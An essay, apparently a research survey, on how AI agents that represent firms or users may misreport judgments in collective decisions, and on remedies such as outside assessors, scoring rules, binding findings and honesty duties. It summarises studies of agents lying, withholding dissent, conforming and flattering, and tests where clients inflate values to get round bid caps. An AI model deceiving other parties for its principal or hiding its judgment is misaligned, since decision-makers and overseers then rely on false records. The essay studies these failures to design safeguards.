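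In a further test with GPT-5.5, false testimony could mislead the group even when the deceiver left before the discussion. The remaining agents found the true location in 93 of 120 runs when the departed agent had said nothing useful, but in only 37 when it had given false testimony. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own made the group much less likely to agree on the false location, but no more likely to find the true one.

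This matters for the firms. Under premise-based voting with five agents, a single false vote changes a finding only if the other four are evenly split. But if an agent shares false evidence before the vote, it can mislead several honest voters, and the collective record will be wrong even though most agents reported sincerely. The experiment shows the effect a lie can have, but not how often a model would lie for its principal, because the deceiver was instructed to lie. The question of where the turnip is also has no separate premises and conclusion.

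*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) divided a decision into something like premises. Three specialist agents judged whether a request broke policy, whether it could cause hidden harm and whether it needed outside oversight. A fourth agent read their views and chose whether to comply, refuse or refer the request to a higher authority. The 2,400 cases came from incident reports in fields such as aviation and emergency management, and the eight models dated from 2024 and 2025.

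Dividing the work didn't improve the decisions. Average accuracy was 59% for a single agent and 55% for the team, and the share of cases the system passed upwards unnecessarily rose from 3.8% to 28.3%. With several of the models, one specialist's recommendation could override the other two. The specialists all served the same principal and had no motive to lie, so the study provides no evidence about strategic misreporting. But it suggests that replacing a vote count with a language model that weighs the reports could make a single false report more influential. Under majority voting, agent 2 needs another vote against the supplier's security, whereas a cautious model might reject the supplier based on agent 2's report alone.

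### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

Agents also give false reports when they have no principal to serve. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said in a discussion with what they answered when told that nobody would see their answer. Most of the experiments used problems in which each agent holds a few private clues and the group can find the answer only by pooling them. They ran nine models in August and September 2026, from the old GPT-4o mini to recent reasoning models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

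Their mathematical model explains when a correct minority can win over a mistaken group. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its view with probability *c*, the withholding rate. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. Agents that state their view may reconsider when they see others disagree, and *γ* measures how strongly this moves them towards the truth. When almost everyone is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

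1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, which means that (1 − *c*)*γ* must be greater than *ca*. The critical withholding rate is therefore

*c** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, *c** is about 0.55. A group can then recover from a wrong start if its agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but not if they hide it 70% of the time.

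Groups further above their critical rate gained less from discussion on three of the four sets of problems, and the fourth showed no clear pattern. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, while telling them to value cohesion increased it. The reasoning models withheld less than the older ones but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer as their own, which lowered their critical rate. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and keep back those that pointed to the correct one. An agent that did this in the supplier case would withhold a shipping record even if its firm had no interest in the contract.

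These agents withheld their doubts to conform to the majority, not out of loyalty, since they had no principal to please. Conformity and loyalty may need different remedies. An instruction to be honest reduced withholding in this study, but Taraz and colleagues found no such improvement when agents were protecting a user. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison, but an agent that stops hiding its doubts from colleagues may still lie for its firm.

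*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) includes a few replies in which agents cited loyalty or gratitude as a reason for their position. Agents discussed questions such as whether to promote an employee, then gave answers off the record. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite remained unconvinced by the candidate and called its public vote a "concession based purely on personal loyalty" to a sponsor who had helped its career. Grok 4 had argued publicly from formal criteria but wrote privately that it supported the promotion out of gratitude to a senior leader. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such replies are. The agents also owed their loyalty to someone in the story, not to a principal who had sent them. Off-the-record answers are still model outputs, and the model may be confessing because the scenario invites it to. Mansuri and colleagues treat private answers as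 measurements and do not claim that they reveal what a model believes.

### Agents that speak for real people

The principals in these experiments are fictional, but those on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, are real. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and can then join discussions on its own. In each discussion, the agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank the proposals. The platform then picks the winner using the Schulze method, which compares the proposals in pairs. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

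The agents' opinions were more alike than their users' views probably were. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. There were only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who agree to an interview may differ from other users. Even so, the results suggest that the agents were partly expressing the models' default views.

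This is a failure to represent the principal, whereas a strategic misreport serves the principal at the group's expense. Habermolt can't provide evidence of strategic misreporting, because its agents aren't supposed to hold judgments of their own from which a report could differ. Its users also rarely checked what their agents had said, and a firm that checked as rarely wouldn't know whether its agent was lying on its behalf. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent, only 8 had ever revised one.

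Low and colleagues compared the platform's method of combining views with nine alternatives on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The platform's statements ranked as the most representative of the participants' views, although the researchers had worried that agents that both write and rank proposals would write to win instead of looking for common ground. The statements were also vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 from the two judges on a scale of 1 to 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about how representative that model's statements were, so the ranking for representativeness is less certain.

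In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, published in July 2026, Low and Duys write that users could manipulate the method by sending several agents or pushing an agent towards a more extreme position. They leave the game-theoretic analysis to future research, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, with three or more proposals, an agent can sometimes help its user by submitting a false ranking. Neither the paper nor the theorem shows how often agents on the platform submit false rankings.

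## Making honest reports compatible with loyalty

If a principal may want either decision, no voting rule that responds to the reports can guarantee that its agent does best by voting sincerely. This result assumes no payments, penalties or checks on the evidence. The three firms can therefore keep premise-based voting and add some of these, which avoids the drawbacks of requiring a supermajority or voting on the conclusion alone. Rauba and colleagues distinguish the *decision rule*, which determines what a group may do, from the *transfer rule*, which assigns rewards and penalties. A loyal agent cares about its principal's interests, so a penalty affects the agent's vote only if it harms the firm.

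### Judges with no stake in the contract

The firms could hire three outside assessor agents to vote on *a* and *b*, and let the connection rule settle *c*. The firms' own agents would supply records and arguments but wouldn't vote. An assessor that gains nothing from either decision has no reason to misstate its view of delivery. If it has any preference, it probably wants to get the findings right, and premise-based voting is strategy-proof for such reason-oriented agents. If the assessors held the same views as agents 1, 2 and 3, they would approve the contract and leave an honest record.

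The firms could also hide the purpose of the questions. An assessor asked only whether a supplier ships on time can't slant its answer to influence a contract it doesn't know about. But a capable model might guess the purpose from the file.

A flat fee may give the assessor too little reason to work hard. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. On a fixed wage he does as little as possible, but a bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The assessor may likewise skim the shipping records. A bonus for each contract that turns out well would again give it a stake in the conclusion, so the firms would have to pay for accurate findings instead.

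The firms would also compete over who appoints the assessors. They could each strike names from a shared list, but if the remaining assessors all run on one model, they may make the same mistakes. Three assessors that always err together are no more accurate than one. The assessors may also depend on the firms for facts. Firm 3's agent can no longer vote against *b*, but if only firm 3 has bought from this supplier before, the agent can still withhold the favourable records.

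### Evidence that others can check

The firms could count only votes that agents back with documents the others can verify. Agent 3 would then have to show late shipments to deny that the supplier is punctual. The effect depends on which votes need proof. Suppose that nobody can forge documents and that sincere agents can always document their views.

| Rule | What an agent can still do alone | Profiles where this can change the decision |
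|---|---|---|
| No proof needed | Falsely accept or reject a premise | 48 of 64 |
| Only a no needs proof | Falsely accept a premise | 33 of 64 |
| Only a yes needs proof | Falsely reject a premise | 15 of 64 |

If only votes against the contract need proof, agent 3 can't block it, but a firm short of parts can still have its agent vouch for a bad supplier. If only votes for the contract need proof, agent 3 can block it by saying that nothing has convinced it. Requiring proof for both prevents both kinds of misreporting, but real agents often can't document an honest impression, so the group might be left with too few votes to decide.

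Genuine documents can also mislead. A supplier that has made a thousand deliveries has probably made thirty late ones, and agent 3 could submit only the records of those thirty. The firms could demand the complete log, but they might still disagree about whether a 97% record counts as "on time". Checking also costs money. Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring works if the supervisor can verify work cheaply and the agents have no incentive to distort what they reveal, but that delegation tends to create the opposite conditions.

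A firm can sometimes back its agent's report with a financial guarantee. Rauba and colleagues mention the used-car seller who offers a warranty, which costs little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't. Firm 1 could similarly promise to cover its partners' losses if the supplier it vouches for delivers late. A firm whose agent votes no can't offer a comparable guarantee, because if no contract is signed, there are no late deliveries to compensate.

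### Scoring reports against later facts

The firms could instead wait to see whether the supplier delivers on time, and charge each firm according to how wrong its agent was. Suppose each agent reports a probability *r* of punctual delivery, and the group counts any report above 0.5 as a yes. Let *x* be 1 if the deliveries turn out punctual and 0 if they don't. The firm then pays *K*(*x* − *r*)², where *K* is the stake. If the agent really believes that the probability is *p*, it expects its firm to pay

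*K*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *K*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²].

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the true belief is the uniquely best report. This one is the quadratic score, or Brier score.

Suppose agent 3 puts the chance of punctual delivery at 80%. If it reports 0.8, its firm expects to pay 0.16*K*. Reporting just under 0.5 would turn its yes into a no but raise the expected payment to about 0.25*K*, so the lie costs about 0.09*K*. If blocking the contract is worth *G* to firm 3, and the lie has probability *q* of changing the outcome, honesty is better only if 0.09*K* > *qG*. In the table, *G* is €50,000, and the values of *q* come from the earlier count of the other agents' possible judgments, treated as equally likely.

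| What agent 3 knows | Chance that the lie blocks the contract | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other votes | 2 in 16 | €69,000 |
| Both others accept *a* | 2 in 4 | €278,000 |
| It has the deciding vote on *b* | Certain | €556,000 |

A flat fine can be smaller than the stake needed under the quadratic score, which lets an agent report a value just short of the threshold, where the lie is smallest. Suppose the agents vote yes or no and a firm pays *F* when its agent's vote proves wrong. Agent 3 expects an honest vote to be wrong 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so lying raises its firm's expected fine by 0.6*F*. A fine of €83,000 is then enough to deter the lie even if agent 3 has the deciding vote. Under both schemes, the required amount rises steeply as the agent becomes less sure.

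| Agent's belief in punctual delivery | Quadratic stake | Flat fine |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | €247,000 | €56,000 |
| 80% | €556,000 | €83,000 |
| 70% | €1.25 million | €125,000 |
| 55% | €20 million | €500,000 |

These figures depend on the firms eventually learning whether the supplier is punctual. If agent 3's lie blocks the contract, the supplier never delivers anything to them, so the report can't be scored and agent 3's firm is charged nothing. The scheme therefore strengthens the motive to block, because an honest agent 3 would have expected its firm to pay 0.16*K*. Replacing the charge with a reward of *K*[1 − (*x* − *r*)²] creates the opposite motive, to let the contract go ahead. An agent that gives the supplier a 5% chance of punctuality could report just over 0.5, let the contract proceed and collect about 0.75*K*, whereas it would earn nothing if its honest report stopped the contract.

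The firms could avoid this by scoring the reports against deliveries to other customers, or by placing a small trial order whatever they decide. If neither is possible, they could sign a random one in twenty of the contracts they had rejected and multiply the fine in those cases by twenty. Deterring agent 3 would then take a fine of about €1.7 million, and the firms would sometimes be bound to a supplier they had good reason to refuse.

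Security is harder to score than delivery because whether a breach occurs in a given year doesn't establish whether the supplier's security was adequate. The firms could score the reports on *a* against a later outside audit, but they would again need to find a disinterested judge.

### Findings that bind the firms later

A cheaper way to discourage false findings is to bind the firms to what the group finds. They could agree, for example, that no firm may use a supplier for its own urgent orders while the group's record lists that supplier as late. This would give agent 3 a stronger reason to tell the truth about *b* if firm 3 expects to need the supplier again. Unlike a scoring scheme, this works even if the contract never goes ahead.

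Agent 3 has less reason to lie the more often the firms will reuse the finding. Knowing nothing about the other votes, agent 3 was willing to lie if blocking the contract was worth more than four times a correct finding on delivery. Suppose blocking is worth ten times as much as a correct finding for one later decision. If two later decisions will rely on the finding, the ratio falls to five and agent 3 still lies. With three, it falls to 3.3 and agent 3 votes honestly. But if agent 3 knows that both of the others accept *a*, the lie can't spoil the finding without also blocking the contract, and agent 3 stays honest only if more than ten later decisions will rely on the finding.

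Precedent helps only when a firm's later interests favour the truth, and firm 2's do not, because it owns a share in a rival. Binding findings would also carry honest mistakes into every later decision.

### A duty of honesty towards everyone

All these measures change what a firm gains from a false report. A duty of honesty instead restricts the agent, which must pursue its firm's interests without ever submitting a judgment it doesn't hold. The voting rule would still be open to manipulation, but agents that kept to the duty wouldn't manipulate it. A firm can't impose this duty on its partners' agents, but a model's developer can, because its training shapes every agent that runs on the model.

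OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version that organises this guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the new Spec where the two values conflict. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers qualify. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. By the same standard, agent 2 wouldn't be allowed to invent a flaw in the supplier's security, even if ordered to stop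 the contract by any means.

The example doesn't cover what happens if firm 2 explicitly orders a false vote. The Spec gives its principles different levels of authority, and users can explicitly override the user-level ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. An honesty rule that firm 2 could override would protect firm 2 from being deceived by its own agent, but it wouldn't protect firms 1 and 3.

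Honesty also has to be compatible with confidentiality. In the October 2025 Model Spec, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told models to refuse to answer questions about confidential instructions rather than lie. If the instructions banned the word "delve" and a user asked whether the instructions mentioned that word, the model was supposed to say neither yes nor no. OpenAI allowed lying only as a last resort, when it was strictly necessary to protect information explicitly marked as confidential, or when a user was clearly trying in bad faith to extract the instructions.

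That exception might matter if agent 1 asked whether agent 2's firm had a stake in a competitor, since refusing to answer would strongly suggest that it did. An agent that opposes the contract may also be able to block it by abstaining, if each premise needs two yes votes. The firms could prevent this by letting a stand-in assessor cast any missing vote.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. A rule gives the other firms something definite to test, but a general disposition to be honest might also cover conduct that a rule against false statements misses, such as adopting a stricter standard of "adequate" security after working out how the vote will go.

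Neither approach helps unless the models follow it, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec at the time discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the change partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Firms that rate their agents by the contracts they win or block could similarly encourage useful lies. A firm also cannot rely on simply adding the duty to its instructions, since Taraz and colleagues found about as many false claims with an instruction never to lie as without one.

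### When a firm misleads its own agent

A firm with an honest agent can still get a false finding into the record by deceiving the agent. Firm 3 could tell agent 3 that the supplier missed three deadlines last year, or give it only the records of late shipments. Agent 3 would then believe that *b* is false and vote accordingly, so the collective record would be inaccurate even though every agent reported honestly.

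Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when it pays to mislead one's own agent. Let θ be what the firm privately knows and wants, *t* what it tells its agent, and π(*t*) the action the agent then takes. The agent's *reach* is the set of all actions that some briefing could produce. With the other agents' behaviour held fixed, let *U*(*m* | θ) be the firm's expected payoff when its agent takes action *m*. The agent's *within-range regret* is

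*W*(θ) = max *U*(*m* | θ) − *U*(π(θ) | θ), with the maximum over all *m* in the agent's reach.

In words, it is the difference between the best result the firm could get from the agent with any briefing and the result it gets with a truthful one. Dube's first theorem states that the most a firm can gain by misleading its agent equals *W*. This holds because choosing a briefing amounts to choosing an action within the agent's reach, so the best briefing produces the best reachable action. A truthful briefing is therefore optimal exactly when the agent responds to the truth with the best action it can reach. Dube calls this loyalty.

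The identity is almost a matter of definition, and Dube presents it as a generalisation of earlier results about bidding agents. It is useful because it separates two reasons an agent may do badly. Either no briefing could make it do better, or it responds to the truth in a way that doesn't serve its principal. Only the second gives the principal a reason to lie. In 60,000 randomly generated games, the agent's regret over actions within its reach was smaller than its regret over all possible actions in 58% of cases.

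For example, an advertiser may use an agent that bids whatever value the advertiser reports. If the winner of the auction pays the second-highest bid, the advertiser does best to report its true value. If the winner pays its own bid, bidding the true value leaves no profit, so the advertiser does better to report a lower value.

In the supplier case, suppose firm 3 opposes the contract, knows that the supplier is punctual, and expects agents 1 and 2 to vote sincerely. The theorem requires only that the agent's report depends on the briefing in a fixed way, so it also covers an agent with a duty of honesty.

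| Agent 3 | Firm 3's briefing on delivery | Report on *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, will lie | True | No | Don't sign |
| Honest, relies on its briefing | True | Yes | Sign |
| Honest, relies on its briefing | False | No | Don't sign |
| Honest, checks the full records itself | False | Yes | Sign |

If blocking the contract is worth €50,000 to firm 3, the honest agent in the second row has a within-range regret of €50,000, and the firm gains that amount by moving to the third row. A firm has no reason to deceive an agent that will lie for it. A duty of honesty can therefore lead the firm to lie in its briefing instead of the agent lying in its report, and the other firms still receive the same false finding.

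### Dube's three-way conflict

Dube applies the same reasoning to *guardrails*, restrictions that alter an agent's action after the agent has chosen it. Suppose a client's best bid is half its true value, but a prudence rule caps bids at 40% of the value the client reports. The client can report 1.25 times its true value, and the cap then allows a bid of 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 times the true value. The rule therefore leaves the bid unchanged and gives the client a reason to exaggerate its value.

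Assume that one action within the agent's reach is better for the principal than all the others. A guardrail may have three properties:

- It is *binding* if a truthful briefing no longer leads to that best action.
- It is *truthful* if a truthful briefing is still the principal's best choice.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some briefing can still produce the best action.

Dube's second theorem proves that no guardrail can be binding, let some briefing still produce the best action, and make a truthful briefing optimal. If some briefing still produces the best action, a truthful briefing can be optimal only if it produces that action too, and then the guardrail isn't binding. In a quantitative version of the theorem, a binding guardrail imposes a minimum total loss, which the designer can divide between lost capability and a reward for misreporting but can't remove.

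Whether the restriction applies before or after the agent chooses can determine which property is lost. If a filter is applied after the choice, a client may still be able to get the best action by exaggerating. If the agent knows which actions are allowed and picks the best of them, the client has no reason to exaggerate, but some actions may be unavailable.

In July 2026 Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding agents. Each bid for a client against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the winner paid its own bid. A cap that the models didn't know about removed 60% of the part of any bid above 40. A client who values the item at 200 wants to bid 100. If the client told the model its true value, the model typically bid 100 and the cap reduced this to 64. The client did best by claiming a value of 375.

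Clients gained by exaggerating with every model. Seventeen of the models bid in the same way, and their clients did best by inflating the value by a factor of 1.76 on average. Under a hard cap of 40, which exaggeration could not get around, honest reporting was optimal with all 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 units of payoff. In another test, five models chose from a short menu of allowed bids. Four picked the best bid for the client, which made honest reporting optimal again, while GPT-4o bid too high.

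These tests are weak evidence about language models' own safety training. Dube imposed the cap, tried 25 reported values on each model and calculated which would have earned the most. If a model bids half of whatever value it is told, the gain from exaggerating follows by arithmetic. But the tests show that current models bid sensibly enough for the arithmetic to apply.

### Whether the conflict extends to honesty

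Dube treats the alignment of a language model as one kind of guardrail but doesn't discuss duties of honesty, so applying the second theorem to them goes further than Dube does. Two of the theorem's conditions fail in the supplier case. First, the guardrail must depend only on the agent's chosen output, but a duty of honesty also depends on what the agent believes, since it forbids voting no on delivery after a true briefing but allows it after a false one. Second, the theorem assumes a single best action, but rejecting both premises and rejecting only *b* are equally good for firm 3, because either blocks the contract.

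A simpler argument from the first theorem shows that the conflict still arises. If the duty leaves firm 3 worse off when it briefs its agent truthfully, and some false briefing would recover the loss, then firm 3 gains by giving that false briefing. This argument doesn't depend on either of the failed conditions. It does assume that the other agents' reports stay fixed, but that matters little here, because a false no on *b* can never help the contract pass, whatever the others do.

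The firms can make candour worthwhile and keep the duty of honesty only if no briefing can produce the false report. In the fourth row of the table, agent 3 reads the full shipping records itself, so firm 3 gains nothing by lying to it. Firm 3 can then no longer block the contract with a falsehood. This is a loss of capability under Dube's theorem, but it is what the other two firms want.

At the extreme, an agent could ignore its firm's briefing altogether. Dube notes that an agent that always does the same thing has no within-range regret but is useless. An agent that ignores only its own firm's briefing, and judges the supplier from shared records, is useful to the group and is in effect a disinterested judge. But the group then loses whatever firm 3 alone knows about the supplier, including facts that would have helped the group decide.

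The firms could measure how much a briefing can change an agent's votes by giving copies of the agent the same records with different briefings and seeing how often the votes change. Dube proves that calculating the gain from misreporting exactly is intractable when there are very many possible briefings, as there are for a language model, and proposes estimating it from samples. Such an estimate applies only to the version of the agent that the firms tested, so they have to test again whenever the provider updates the model, even if it doesn't tell them.
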